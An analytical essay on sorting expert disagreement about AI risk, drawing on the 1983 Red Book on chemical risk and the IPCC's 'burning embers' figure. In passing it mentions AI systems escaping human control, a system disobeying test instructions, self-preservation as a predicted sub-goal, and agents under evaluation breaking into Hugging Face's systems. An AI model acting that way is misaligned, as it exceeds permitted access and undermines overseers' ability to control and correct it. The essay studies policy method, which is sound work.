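# Separating empirical, conceptual and value disagreement in AI risk assessments

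## Four ways experts can disagree about AI risk

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how much harm the technology could do. Some expect AI systems to escape human control within a decade or so and cause irreversible damage. Others think this is very unlikely, or doubt that the idea makes sense. Governments meanwhile have to write laws and budgets, and they depend on reports that gather expert opinion for much of what they know about AI. Such a report can record only that experts disagree, or it can also state what they disagree about, which may be the facts so far, the meaning of a word, the course of the future or the amount of risk worth running.

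The most formal reports of this sort are official scientific assessments. Governments or an international body appoint a group of experts, who review the research and tell policymakers what researchers know, what they don't know and where they disagree. The group normally leaves the choice of policy to others. The best-known example is the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (United Nations University, 2025) notes that people often compare the newer panel on AI with the IPCC.

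There are two international assessments of AI. One grew out of the intergovernmental AI Safety Summit held at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Over 100 experts contributed to its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which makes no specific policy recommendations. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel that advised its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The other assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair this panel of 40 scientists and other experts. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel describes its mandate as staying "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" while documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements",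 which could mean either counting the disagreements or sorting them (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

### The four kinds

An *empirical disagreement* is a dispute about present or past facts that better data could settle. For example, two researchers may disagree about whether an AI system disobeyed its instructions during a test, and how often. They can check the logs, or run the test again if the logs are incomplete. Rerunning the test may be expensive, and a company may refuse to share the logs, but both researchers know what sort of evidence would prove one of them wrong.

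A *conceptual disagreement* is a dispute about what a term covers, and it can remain when both sides agree on all the facts. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers gives the example of two people who accept everything astronomers have measured about Pluto but differ over whether it is a planet. More measurements won't settle this. They need to agree on a usage or, failing that, use two separate words. Chalmers proposes a test, which is to forbid the disputed term and see whether the two can still state something on which they disagree. If they can't, their dispute was probably only about the word. Such disputes may still matter. Chalmers points out that what counts as "murder" or "marriage" is in some sense a question about words, and that the answer can make a serious difference to people's lives. The same would be true of a legal definition of an AI accident.

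Then there is *extrapolation disagreement*, a dispute about what will happen or what causes what, beyond the range of present data. Will AI systems go on improving until 2035 at the pace of recent years? Would a safeguard that works on today's systems also hold back much more capable ones? Nobody has data on systems that do not exist yet. Time will settle the forecasts. Research on causes can narrow the dispute sooner, because researchers who understand why a safeguard works are in a better position to judge whether it will go on working. (Causal claims about existing systems are another matter. An experiment can test those now, so a dispute over them is empirical.)

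People who agree on the facts, definitions and forecast may still have a *value disagreement*, a dispute about what is good or bad, or how much risk is acceptable. Two people might assign the same probability to the same accident, but one would accept the risk for faster medical research and the other would not. A more precise probability will not resolve their disagreement, so they have to negotiate. In a democracy, that is largely the work of parliaments and ministers.

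Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) similarly match disputes to remedies in *Why They Disagree*, using five types of premise. They say that collecting data can resolve differences over facts, translation can resolve differences over definitions, and critical tests can decide between beliefs about causes. When people disagree about values, they think more information is unlikely to help and look to bargaining or a partial political settlement.

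### One question, four kinds of "no"

A hypothetical case shows how much difference it can make to sort disagreements by type. A minister's office asks ten experts, "Is loss of control over AI likely by 2035?" Loss of control broadly means that AI systems operate outside human control. Six experts answer yes and four answer no, and each of the four disagrees with the six for a different reason.

A tester whose job is to try to make AI systems misbehave has read the same incident records as the six and thinks they misread them. He believes the systems followed badly written instructions and that no current system resists control at all. He bases his "no" on the evidence about existing systems.

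The lawyer agrees with the six about the evidence. He even expects that by 2035 some AI system will run for days against its operators' wishes. But he wouldn't call that loss of control, because he uses the term only when humans never get control back. The six use the term more loosely, in a sense close to the one in the UN panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which covers any case where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

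An economist agrees with the six about the evidence and the definition, but he expects shortages of electricity and training data to slow progress before AI systems become capable enough to escape human control.

The last is a retired regulator, who disputes none of this and puts the chance at 3%. She answers no because she considers 3% "not likely enough to matter". One of the six also puts the chance at 3%, but he answered yes because he considers that likely enough for a harm of this size.

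An *undifferentiated report* is an assessment whose authors give the range of verdicts, or state that experts disagree, without stating about what. On this panel it could read:

> Six of the ten experts consulted think loss of control over AI is likely by 2035, and four do not.

Both sentences are true. The minister can respond by siding with the six because they are more numerous, putting the matter off until the experts agree, or ordering further research. But the minister can't tell what the research should be about, and in the cases of the lawyer and the regulator, no research would make any difference. The result could have been worse if the office had happened to ask only the four. In the same style of report, the minister would then have read that all experts consulted consider loss of control unlikely, even though one of them, the lawyer, expects the same events that worry the six.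 Chalmers mentions this reverse of the verbal dispute, in which people seem to agree only because they mean different things by a word.

A *labelled report* is an assessment whose authors state which kind of disagreement lies behind the divergent verdicts:

Of ten experts consulted, six consider loss of control over AI likely by 2035 and four do not, each for a different reason. The first does not think that records of recent incidents show current systems resisting control (empirical disagreement). The second expects systems to run against their operators' wishes for days at a time, but reserves the term "loss of control" for cases that humans can never reverse (conceptual disagreement). Under the other nine experts' definition, he would have answered yes, and the split would be seven to three. The third expects shortages of electricity and data to slow progress before 2035, which present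 data cannot settle (extrapolation disagreement). The fourth puts the chance at 3% and considers that too low to act on, while one of the six gives the same figure and considers it high enough to act on (value disagreement).

Now the minister has four different things to do. To deal with the tester's objection, the minister can send the incident records to an outside laboratory and have an answer in months. The lawyer's objection goes to the officials who draft the bill, since they must decide in any case whether it covers a system that escapes for a week and is then back under control. Neither step helps with the economist, who may be right and will not know for years. Here the minister can propose duties that begin only when AI systems reach a stated level of capability. If progress slows as he expects, few companies will ever have to comply. (This assumes that somebody can measure the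 level, and that duties which begin at that point do not begin too late.)

The regulator gives the same estimate as a colleague who voted the other way, so the experts have nothing to find out, and the minister learns nothing more about AI from her "no." It is up to the minister and parliament to decide whether a country should accept a 3% chance of this harm, and the regulator's opinion on that carries no more weight than any other citizen's.

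### Why the kinds mix

Real experts may disagree for several reasons at once, unlike these four, who each have exactly one. Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare what Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio had said about jobs in separate podcast interviews. Neither man disputes that AI will eliminate jobs, but the comparison identified four points at the root of their disagreement. Two are about causes: whether the gains will spread or concentrate, and whether displaced workers will adapt without deliberate policy. The other two are about values: whether the transition is desirable given the harm to social stability, and whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action. Koçak and colleagues presume that evidence can resolve the causal questions and that the value questions need negotiation. Labeling the whole dispute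 as either causal or value-based would therefore misclassify two of the four points.

Sometimes it isn't clear which label fits. In ordinary English "likely" means something like "more probable than not", so perhaps the regulator was only refusing to use the word for a chance of 3%. Chalmers's test can settle this by forbidding the word "likely" and asking the regulator and her colleague whether the government should spend a billion to bring the chance down from 3% to 1%. If both would spend the money, their dispute was about a word. If she still says no, it was about values. Whoever writes the assessment has to go back and ask them, which is one practical drawback of a labelled report. Chalmers admits that the test can fail for a very basic word such as "good", because people forbidden to use it may have no other words in which to state a real dispute. He thinks such cases are rare in English,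 but his own example is a moral term.

A dispute that looks empirical can also depend on values. The tester may want to see more incidents than the six do before he accepts that current systems resist control, because a false alarm troubles him more than a missed warning. If so, new incident records may not change his mind.

The line between empirical and extrapolation disagreement also shifts over time. The economist makes a factual claim about whether progress will slow before 2035, and anyone will be able to check it in 2035. It differs from a claim about the past decade only in that present data fit both outcomes. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or levels off, continues at current rates, or speeds up dramatically. Better methods can remove some of this uncertainty. In *Why do experts disagree?*, Deroover, Knight and colleagues (2022) distinguish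 gaps in knowledge, which researchers can in principle close, from inherent uncertainty about the future, which they cannot remove.

Assessors have started to make this distinction, though it is hard to maintain. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel separated what the incident showed from possible future trajectories, which amounts to labelling one of the four kinds of disagreement.

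### The question, and two doubts

An assessment that names the kind of disagreement may serve policymakers better than one that reports only that experts disagree. The invented minister was clearly better off with the labels, but each expert in that example had one clear reason, which makes disagreements look easier to classify than they are.

It may not be possible to separate the kinds of disagreement at all. Chalmers defends a distinction between questions of fact and questions of language, but grants that many philosophers have denied it. He also holds that no sentence is a matter of words in itself, since two people may have a purely verbal dispute over a sentence while two others, with different background beliefs, have a substantive dispute over the same one. If he is right, each label applies to a pair of disputants, and a panel split six to four contains 24 opposing pairs. The invented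 example needs only four labels because the six think so nearly alike.

Some causes of disagreement fall outside the four kinds. Drawing on earlier literature and interviews with experts, Deroover and colleagues list ten causes, including differences in competence, financial interest and access to evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which those who worried least were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The survey doesn't establish whether unfamiliarity reduces worry or the reverse, since people who see no danger have little reason to read about it. Either way, an assessor could label such an expert's argument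 correctly and miss that the expert had never encountered the opposing argument. Koçak and colleagues accept this limit in their own work, which examines where arguments diverge but not why people hold them.

The other doubt is whether the labels help anyone. Koçak and colleagues argue that sorting disagreements this way can show observers and policymakers where new evidence or discussion would be useful, even if the disputants never change their minds. That is plausible, but their study didn't test it, because it categorized what speakers said and did not measure how readers use the categories. Deroover and colleagues are more guarded about their own list, which they made to help the public cope with conflicting health advice. One expert they interviewed warned that people who can explain a disagreement may still be unable to resolve it. Deroover and colleagues also take seriously the worry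 that teaching people why experts disagree could make them cynical about science, and they call for tests of whether their list works in practice.

Unlike a member of the public reading about wine and heart disease, a minister may have staff to follow up each label. A minister may also prefer not to act on AI, and could then read "extrapolation disagreement" as "speculation" and wait for data. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence about AI risks comes slowly while the systems improve quickly, so waiting for conclusive data can leave a society exposed, but acting too early can lock in measures that don't work.

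## The 1983 Red Book: separating risk assessment from risk management

American regulators faced this choice between acting early and waiting for data in the 1970s, over chemicals that might cause cancer. Congress had passed a series of new health and environmental laws, and laboratories could detect suspect chemicals at ever lower concentrations. For a few substances, such as asbestos, the evidence of harm was clear, but for most it was thin. Researchers had firmly linked fewer than 30 agents with cancer in people. Some 1,500 had reportedly caused it in animal tests, and nobody had tested more than about 7,000 of the five million known substances. These figures come from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which people in the field call the Red Book. (The council is the operating agency of the US academies of science and engineering.)

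The agencies had to decide anyway, and their methods for estimating risk soon drew criticism also. Manufacturers thought the rules were too burdensome, and others thought the delays were callous. When regulators moved to take the sweetener saccharin off the market, Congress passed a law to stop them. Some critics feared that policy was distorting the science, and that an agency might interpret evidence differently depending on whether it wanted to ban a chemical. They proposed taking the scientific work away from the agencies. Congress ordered a study of the proposal, and a committee of 14 people from universities, the chemical industry, a car workers' union and elsewhere worked on it from October 1981 to January 1983.

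The committee distinguished two tasks. *Risk assessment* means finding out how likely and how large a harm is. *Risk management* means deciding what to do about a risk, including how much of it to accept. The committee held that risk management necessarily involves value judgments.

### Four steps and one chemical

The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. In hazard identification, assessors determine whether a chemical can cause a disease. In dose-response assessment, they work out how the probability of the disease rises with the dose. In exposure assessment, they estimate how many people are exposed to the chemical, in what amounts and for how long. In risk characterization, they combine the results to estimate how much illness to expect, and describe the uncertainty.

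Dimethylnitrosamine, which causes cancer in rats, shows where the data run out. In a standard animal test of the time, one group of animals received the highest dose it could tolerate, a second group received half of that, and a third received none. The doses had to be high, or a test of affordable size could miss the effect. People usually meet far smaller doses, so assessors fitted a curve to the results and followed it down to the range that mattered. But several curves fit such data about equally well. The committee cited three estimates of the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million:

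| Model | Dose for one cancer in a million rats |
|---|---|
| One-hit | 0.03 parts per billion |
| Multistage | 0.04 parts per billion |
| Multihit | 2.7 parts per billion |

The highest figure is 90 times the lowest. In the one-hit model a single event in a cell can start a tumour, so at low doses a tenth of the dose brings a tenth of the risk. In a multihit model the cell needs several such events. If it needs two, a tenth of the dose brings only about a hundredth of the risk, and the two curves drift apart as the dose shrinks. (In its own comment on these figures the committee got the direction wrong, and called the one-hit risk per unit of dose the lower one.)

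If the rats' feed contains one part per billion of the chemical, the one-hit model predicts that about 33 rats in a million would get cancer from it, and the multihit model predicts fewer than one. A regulator whose threshold for action is one in a million would restrict the chemical based on the first estimate but not the second.

More experiments would hardly have helped. The largest on record used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to measure the dose that raises the number of tumours by 1%, whereas regulators often worry about risks a thousand times smaller. Most specialists ruled out one family of curves because they could think of no biological mechanism that would produce it, but they could not rule out a threshold, a dose below which the chemical does no harm. The large experiment seemed to show a threshold for bladder cancer, until analysts replotted the data on a finer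 scale and found tumours increasing with dose even at the lowest doses.

To get from results in rats to a figure for people, assessors also had to convert the dose, for instance by body weight or skin area. The figure could vary by a factor of up to 35 depending on the method, and the committee knew of no established scientific basis for preferring one method over another.

Two toxicologists who argue about which curve is right have an extrapolation disagreement. The agency can't wait for them to resolve it, so it must choose a curve on other grounds, most obviously how much it prefers a false alarm to a missed danger. People who disagree about that choice then also have a value disagreement.

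### Inference options

The committee called the scientifically plausible ways of bridging such a gap *inference options*. It listed 25 points in hazard identification at which assessors may have to choose between them, and another 13 in dose-response assessment. One such choice is whether to count benign tumours as evidence that a chemical causes cancer. Some benign tumours probably turn malignant and others probably don't. An assessor who counts them all will often find more chemicals hazardous, so this is the more "conservative" option in the committee's terms. Another choice is whether a study that finds an effect should outweigh an equally good study that finds none.

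A scientist who relies on the most sensitive strain of mice may regard that as a judgment about mice, while an official may see it as a decision about how cautious the government should be. The National Research Council's committee thought both were partly right, because such a choice mixes fact, experience and personal values that are hard to separate. This makes it difficult to write a labelled report, since the assessors would have to label their own judgments and may sincerely mislabel them. Some philosophers go further and argue that values enter whenever a scientist decides that the evidence is sufficient. The committee still concluded that assessors could identify most of the places where policy entered an assessment, although science and policy would always mix.

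The Red Book's main remedy was the *inference guideline*, a written choice among the options that an agency makes in advance and then applies to a whole series of chemicals. Policy can influence an assessment in two ways. An agency might choose cautious options for every chemical, and outsiders could then see the policy and argue with it. Or it might choose cautious options only for the chemicals it already wants to regulate, which was what the critics feared. An agency that must use one dose-response curve for all chemicals can't pick the curve to suit a particular manufacturer. Choosing the curve still involves a value judgment, but people can contest it before they know whom it will hurt.

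The committee wanted all federal agencies to use the same guidelines, but to be able to depart from them when the evidence on a particular chemical justified it. It also wanted agencies to write assessments that explained why they chose each option, independent scientists to review the major assessments, and a standing board to keep the guidelines up to date.

### One institution or two

The Red Book recommended "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering what to do about them, but it advised against moving assessment into a separate organization.

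Moving the assessors to a separate body would not give them more data, and the committee considered the shortage of data the basic problem. A separate body would also respond less readily to the agencies' deadlines and priorities. Assessors and managers need to talk to each other, because managers comparing two possible rules need an estimate of the risk under each. Congress had tried something like this in 1970, when it placed the health experts the workplace safety agency was to rely on in a different department, hoping they would be less open to political influence there. The committee looked at this and other arrangements in four agencies and found that none had a clear advantage. The agencies differed in so many ways that it called any prediction about reorganizing them "unavoidably judgmental". The committee's argument for a conceptual distinction also rested on experience, and it did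 not test whether the distinction leads to better decisions.

*Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits* (Belzer, 2012) describes assessment as "positive", or about what is the case, and management as "normative", or about what ought to be done. This subtly misreads the Red Book, because the committee placed some policy judgments inside assessment, including the choice of a cautious curve, and called them *risk assessment policy*. It wanted to keep out considerations specific to one case, such as the economic importance of the chemical under review. On this view, an assessor may use the cautious curve for all chemicals but may not switch to another curve for one chemical because 5,000 jobs depend on it.

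The committee did not expect any of this to end the controversies. It thought much of the criticism of risk assessment really came from people who disliked the decisions, and that better assessments would not reconcile them to those decisions.

### Two revisions

The 1983 committee treated risk characterization as the easiest of the four steps. It thought the step required no new scientific knowledge, although judgments about how to group people of different sensitivity might affect the result. In 1996 another National Research Council committee devoted *Understanding Risk* to this step because risk characterizations had fallen short in many controversial decisions. The report's examples include long-term planning for the Everglades and the operation of a waste incinerator.

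The National Research Council blamed poor techniques and persistent uncertainty, but also a misconception of what risk characterization is. It now described risk characterization as a matter of complex, value-laden judgments. For example, an assessor of a hypothetical incinerator could report the expected number of deaths across the whole city or the risk to the family living closest to the chimney. Both figures may be correct, yet they can favour different decisions, and the assessor cannot determine by measurement which to put on the first page.

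The proposed remedy was for experts and the people affected to discuss such questions during the assessment, not only after it. Residents may lack technical training but have information that the experts need. The National Academies text calls this combination of analysis and deliberation an *analytic-deliberative process*, and treats the two as equally important in understanding a risk. Scientists already deliberate when they review each other's papers, so the idea was not entirely new to science. The process takes time and money. The National Research Council accepted that worries about practicality were legitimate, and suggested matching the process to the needs of each decision.

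The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had followed much of the 1983 advice, and the National Research Council credited it with writing guidelines for risk assessment, but some of the agency's major assessments had become very slow. The council's next revision, *Science and Decisions* (2009), keeps the Red Book's concepts but places them in a broader framework for making decisions and changes the order of work. In the older model, scientists supplied findings, assessors turned them into a risk estimate, and managers then considered what to do. Levy (2009), in *An Overview of "Science and Decisions"*, describes the newer view as treating assessment as a way to compare options for managing a risk, "not as an end in itself".

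Starting with the options also helps an assessor see early which disagreements affect the decision. If a plant has two possible filters and one is better on every plausible dose-response curve, the agency can choose it while toxicologists still disagree about which curve is right. An assessor who starts with the chemical may spend years on that dispute even though it doesn't affect the choice. The 2009 committee kept inference guidelines, but it had to return to the old problem of deciding when new research on a chemical is good enough to replace the standard assumption.

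### When the developer makes both judgments

In July 2025 the European Commission released the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers "systemic" risks from the most advanced models, which are large-scale harms, including loss of control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

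*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an entry in an online wiki, describes a code that separates analysing a risk from deciding whether to accept it, but leaves both to the company that signs the code. The company first analyses each systemic risk by modelling how the harm could come about, testing the AI model and monitoring it after release, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. Under a separate commitment, it specifies criteria for an acceptable risk, determines whether the model meets them, and uses the result to decide whether to go on developing, offering or using the model.

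That alone doesn't violate the Red Book's distinction, since the 1983 committee was content for one agency to do both tasks. But Congress had set much of the agencies' standard of acceptable risk by law. Some statutes required them to weigh costs against benefits, and one clause banned food additives that cause cancer. Under the code, the company writes the criteria itself. It also expects to earn money from the model, whereas the agencies didn't sell the products they assessed. The committee had warned that an assessment loses credibility if people even suspect that a product's economic importance has influenced it. Such suspicion is hard to avoid when the assessor owns the product.

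Stating the criteria in advance helps, for the same reason that inference guidelines do, but it doesn't settle how to judge from test results whether a model meets them. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model that can break into a well-defended computer network. In tests, the model gets most of the way in but never fully. Real attackers will have more time than the testers had, and perhaps better tools. One assessor takes the failed attempts as sufficient evidence that the model can't do it. Another adds a margin for what attackers may get out of the model later, and concludes that it probably can. The test results fit both readings, much as the rat data fit several curves. A company in a hurry could keep its published criterion and still get the answer it wants by choosing the first reading. A uniform guideline, written before any company had a launch date to protect, would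 set the same margin for all of them.

The code also requires independent evaluators to test the model, unless the company cannot find a qualified evaluator or shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. This resembles the independent scientific review that the 1983 committee wanted. Evaluators can catch a badly designed test, but the company still sets the acceptance criteria. From 2 August 2026, the Commission may enforce the underlying rules by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

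So the distinction still helps organize the work, but it gives weaker protection than the Red Book committee intended. Two companies may both declare a risk acceptable, one because it estimates the chance of disaster at one in a million and the other because it estimates one in a thousand and accepts that risk. The second company's conclusion rests on a value judgment that a parliament might want to make for itself. Officials can tell the two cases apart only if each company records its estimate separately from its criterion for acceptable risk and explains how it derived the estimate from its tests.

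## How the IPCC handles "dangerous" climate change

Companies that sign the EU code write their own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas governments agreed on a shared criterion for climate change in 1992. Article 2 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change commits countries to halting the build-up of greenhouse gases before it causes "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". They should do so soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, food production to remain secure and economic development to continue sustainably. The article does not define "dangerous" or specify a temperature limit.

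Countries could disagree about what counts as "dangerous" climate change largely because they have different values, even though the disagreement looks like a conceptual one that they could end by agreeing on a usage. If they applied Chalmers's test and stopped using the word "dangerous", a low-lying island state and an oil exporter could still disagree about how much warming to allow.

In its Third Assessment Report (2001), the IPCC wrote that the sciences can provide essential evidence for decisions about what is dangerous, but that such decisions "are value judgments determined through socio-political processes". It expected the answer to vary among regions, because both the damage and the capacity to adapt vary. It also used the Red Book's terms, describing risk assessment as informing decision makers' choices about risk management.

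### Five columns

Governments still needed something they could use. The IPCC's authors sorted the possible harms into five "reasons for concern" and drew a column for each, with rising global temperature up the side:

- Unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs, tropical glaciers and some indigenous communities.
- Extreme weather, such as heat waves, floods and droughts.
- The distribution of impacts, meaning how much harder climate change hits some regions and groups than others.
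- Aggregate impacts, which are worldwide totals such as money lost or people affected.
- Large-scale singular events, such as the disintegration of the Greenland ice sheet.

In the figure, nicknamed "burning embers", each column starts white at the bottom, where there is little or no risk, and turns yellow where some systems suffer or the risk becomes more significant. It turns red where the harm is substantial and more widespread or severe. The colours blend into each other because the exact temperatures were uncertain.

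*The Colour of Risk* (Mahony and Hulme, 2012) reconstructs the history of the IPCC's "burning embers" diagram from interviews with 11 of the scientists involved. Few studies of climate impacts existed at the time, but the format required a temperature for every change of colour, so the scientists had to use personal judgment. They considered running the columns from green to red, like an earlier "traffic light" diagram, but rejected this because green would suggest that some warming was safe. They ordered the columns partly for looks, so that the yellow would rise from left to right.

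The figure does not rank the columns or add them up, which is probably its most useful feature for separating kinds of disagreement. In the 2014 version, warming of 2 °C brings high risk to unique and threatened systems but only moderate risk of aggregate impacts. A government that cares most about the survival of species may therefore want a lower limit than one that cares most about total economic damage. Because both accept the risk levels in every column, they can see that they disagree about values.

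### Placing a transition

The Fifth Assessment Report (2014) replaced the loose description of colours with four levels of risk. *IPCC Reasons for Concern regarding climate change risks* (O'Neill, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2017) explains the method. Risk becomes Moderate at the temperature where scientists can detect impacts and attribute them to climate change with at least medium confidence. It becomes High where impacts are severe and widespread, and Very High where risk is high on all the criteria and the ability to adapt is limited. The criteria are the probability and timing of a harm, its magnitude, whether it is persistent or irreversible, and how far people can reduce it.

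Even with these definitions, the authors had to use their own judgment to decide where High risk from extreme weather begins. They put it at about 1.6 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. Climate models projected that by about 2035, with average warming still below that level, 25 to 30% of daily maximum temperatures would exceed a threshold that only about 10% exceeded between 1961 and 1990. The authors chose 2035 partly because projections up to then depend little on future emissions. O'Neill and colleagues call the choice of 1.6 °C "somewhat subjective", since few studies had projected the effects of more extreme heat.

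The history of the first and last columns reflects both evidence and judgment. The table gives the temperatures at which risk in these columns became substantial (in the early versions) or High (in 2014). The first two versions measured warming from about 1990, so their figures here include an extra 0.6 °C to match the pre-industrial baseline.

| Version | Unique and threatened systems | Large-scale singular events |
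|---|---|---|
| 2001 report | 1.6–2.6 °C | above 4.6–5.6 °C |
| 2009 update | 0.6–1.6 °C | from about 3.1 °C |
| 2014 report, slightly revised in 2017 | 1.1–1.6 °C | 1.6–4.0 °C |

Between 2001 and 2009, the first column moved mainly because scientists had more evidence. They had observed more damage to polar and mountain ecosystems and become more confident that warming would harm coral reefs. They also had a new estimate that 20 to 30% of known plant and animal species were likely to face a higher risk of extinction if warming exceeded 1.5 to 2.5 °C above late twentieth-century levels.

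The lower end of the range then rose by half a degree in 2014 because the scale had changed. The new scale set the start of High risk roughly halfway between the points where risk becomes Moderate and Very High, though projections for the Arctic and for coral reefs also informed the choice. A reader who compared only the colours could wrongly conclude that the reefs were doing better.

The last column depends mostly on ice. By 2009, observations suggested that the ice sheets might lose ice faster than the models of the time predicted. The IPCC had medium confidence that warming of 1 to 4 °C above the 1990 level would melt at least part of the Greenland ice sheet over centuries to millennia. The 2009 update started the red at 2.5 °C, the midpoint of that range. The range came from the evidence, but choosing the midpoint was a judgment, much like choosing a dose-response curve for rats. A more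 cautious team could have started the red at 1 °C on the same evidence.

For the 2014 version, the authors also considered the Last Interglacial, when ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica raised sea levels greatly although the planet was at most 2 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. This was one reason they showed the risk rising fastest between 1.6 and 2.6 °C. They kept the column below Very High at every temperature in the figure because the ice might melt slowly enough for people to adapt.

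In its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC found high to very high risks in all five categories, which *Anxiety and Worry about Six Categories of Climate Change Impacts* describes as a significant increase since 2014. In *Burning Embers*, Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues (2020) compared the figures across reports and found that the assessed risk at a given temperature had generally risen with each assessment. They attribute this to accumulating evidence. In the two columns above, evidence mostly explains the direction of change, but the exact positions depend a good deal on judgment.

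### The figure that governments refused

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report (2007) doesn't include the "burning embers" figure. The report updates the reasons for concern in its text, but its authors decided only late in the process to update the figure as well. When they presented it at a plenary session, government delegations had a procedural reason to object because the underlying chapter didn't contain it.

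Stephen Schneider, who helped lead the chapter, recalled that "four fossil fuel dependent countries accepted the text but refused the figure", apparently because it was "too much of a judgment". The New York Times journalist Andrew Revkin, quoted in Grist, reported that the main opposition came from officials of the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Mahony and Hulme add that time was short and that some of the working group's own leaders objected to the framework. According to *Climate ‘Embers’ Burning Brighter* (2009), some scientists found the colour bars too vague or subjective, and some governments found them too unnerving.

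In 2009 Smith, Schneider and colleagues, most of them chapter authors, published the figure in a journal article instead, *Assessing dangerous climate change*. They point out that the judgments behind it had passed three rounds of IPCC review and that governments had approved them in the summaries for policymakers. If so, the four countries can't have objected only to the presence of judgment, since they had accepted it in words. The red columns were much easier to understand at a glance than the text, and perhaps less acceptable to a country that sells oil or burns a lot of coal. None of the four kinds of disagreement quite covers such a motive.

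### From the embers to Paris

From 2013 to 2015 the parties to the climate convention held a dialogue with experts on whether their goal of keeping warming below 2 °C was adequate. O'Neill and colleagues write that the embers informed this dialogue. They read the figure as showing that, at 2 °C of warming, the risks to unique systems and from extreme weather are High, and the risks from the unequal distribution of impacts and from large-scale events are Moderate to High. Limiting warming to 1.5 °C would lower the first two risks to the transition between Moderate and High.

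The experts could describe this difference, but governments had to decide whether it was worth the extra cost. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they aimed to hold warming "well below 2 °C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. That left little room. Earth League and Future Earth's *The 10 Science ‘Must Knows’ on Climate Change* (2017) reports that the world in 2016 was already about 1.1 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. The IPCC never explicitly prescribed either limit, as *Threshold, budget and deadline* notes, although the IPCC's figure helped to establish the idea that a threshold exists.

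O'Neill and colleagues think the embers contributed to the tougher goal, but some of them helped make the figure, so they are not neutral judges of its influence. *A methodological framework to operationalize climate risk management* goes further and holds that the embers informed both the 2 °C target, which governments adopted in 2010, and the later 1.5 °C target. But the scientists behind the traffic-light diagram had proposed 2 °C in 1991, before the embers existed, as the point where the light turns red. It is hard to know what governments would have agreed in Paris without the embers, though they at least gave governments a common description of what half a degree would change.

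### Whether "high risk" is already a verdict

Mahony and Hulme doubt that the figure leaves the value judgment to governments. People associated red with danger and fear long before anyone used it to show high temperatures on a chart, so a red column suggests danger to readers even without the word "dangerous".

Some of the figure's own makers used it this way. In 2004 Schneider and a colleague, Michael Mastrandrea, took the temperature at which each column turns red as a threshold of dangerous interference. They called the red zones "a consensus estimate" of such interference and calculated that climate policy could cut its probability from about 45% to nearly zero. Both men also co-wrote the 2009 update, which has a caption warning readers not to interpret the colours as dangerous interference, because that is a value judgment. Yet the same article concludes that the temperature range from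 which a consensus definition of dangerous interference might be drawn "is getting lower". *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity* (Mahony 2015) found that people had used the figure to argue both for and against a global threshold of danger.

O'Neill and colleagues reply, in effect, that the levels follow explicit criteria and that the figure should "inform (but not determine)" judgments about danger. The criteria work well for the first transition, because someone who cares nothing for coral can still confirm that reefs have bleached and that warming caused it. They work less well for High risk, which requires "severe" impacts, because calling an impact severe is partly a description and partly a value judgment.

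The criteria have also changed. The 2007 report left out the last of the seven criteria on its authors' list, the importance of the system at risk, because they considered importance a subjective matter for decision makers. The 2014 report restored it as something to take into account when judging the magnitude of a harm.

The column for aggregate impacts has the same problem. Smith and colleagues found that the temperature at which red starts depended on what they counted. Estimates of economic loss put it no higher than just above 2 °C over the 1990 level, but counting the people affected could justify a lower temperature. Climate research cannot determine whether money or people should count for more. O'Neill and colleagues admit that assessment authors disagree about how serious particular risks are.

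The criteria help readers find the value judgments but don't remove them. Zommers and colleagues recommend a standardized, transparent procedure for collecting expert judgments, which would make successive figures easier to compare but couldn't settle what to count. Mahony and Hulme want scientists to communicate the diversity of values as well as the uncertainty. For aggregate impacts, IPCC authors could easily do this by listing monetary impacts and impacts on people in separate columns.

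### What AI assessors could borrow

An AI assessment could also use separate columns, for example for weapons misuse, job losses and loss of control, and leave governments to weigh them. It could adopt the IPCC's criterion for Moderate risk by applying the label once researchers have detected a harm and traced it to AI. This requires good incident records but no forecast.

AI risk assessors have no equivalent of the temperature scale. Governments that disagree about other parts of the IPCC's "burning embers" diagram still agree on what 2 °C is, and they can write it into a treaty. For AI, the candidates include the computing power used to train a system, its test scores and the length of the tasks it can complete. These measure different things, and experts have not agreed on one that tracks danger. Without a common scale, assessors can't show that "high risk" now begins at a lower level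 than in their last report.

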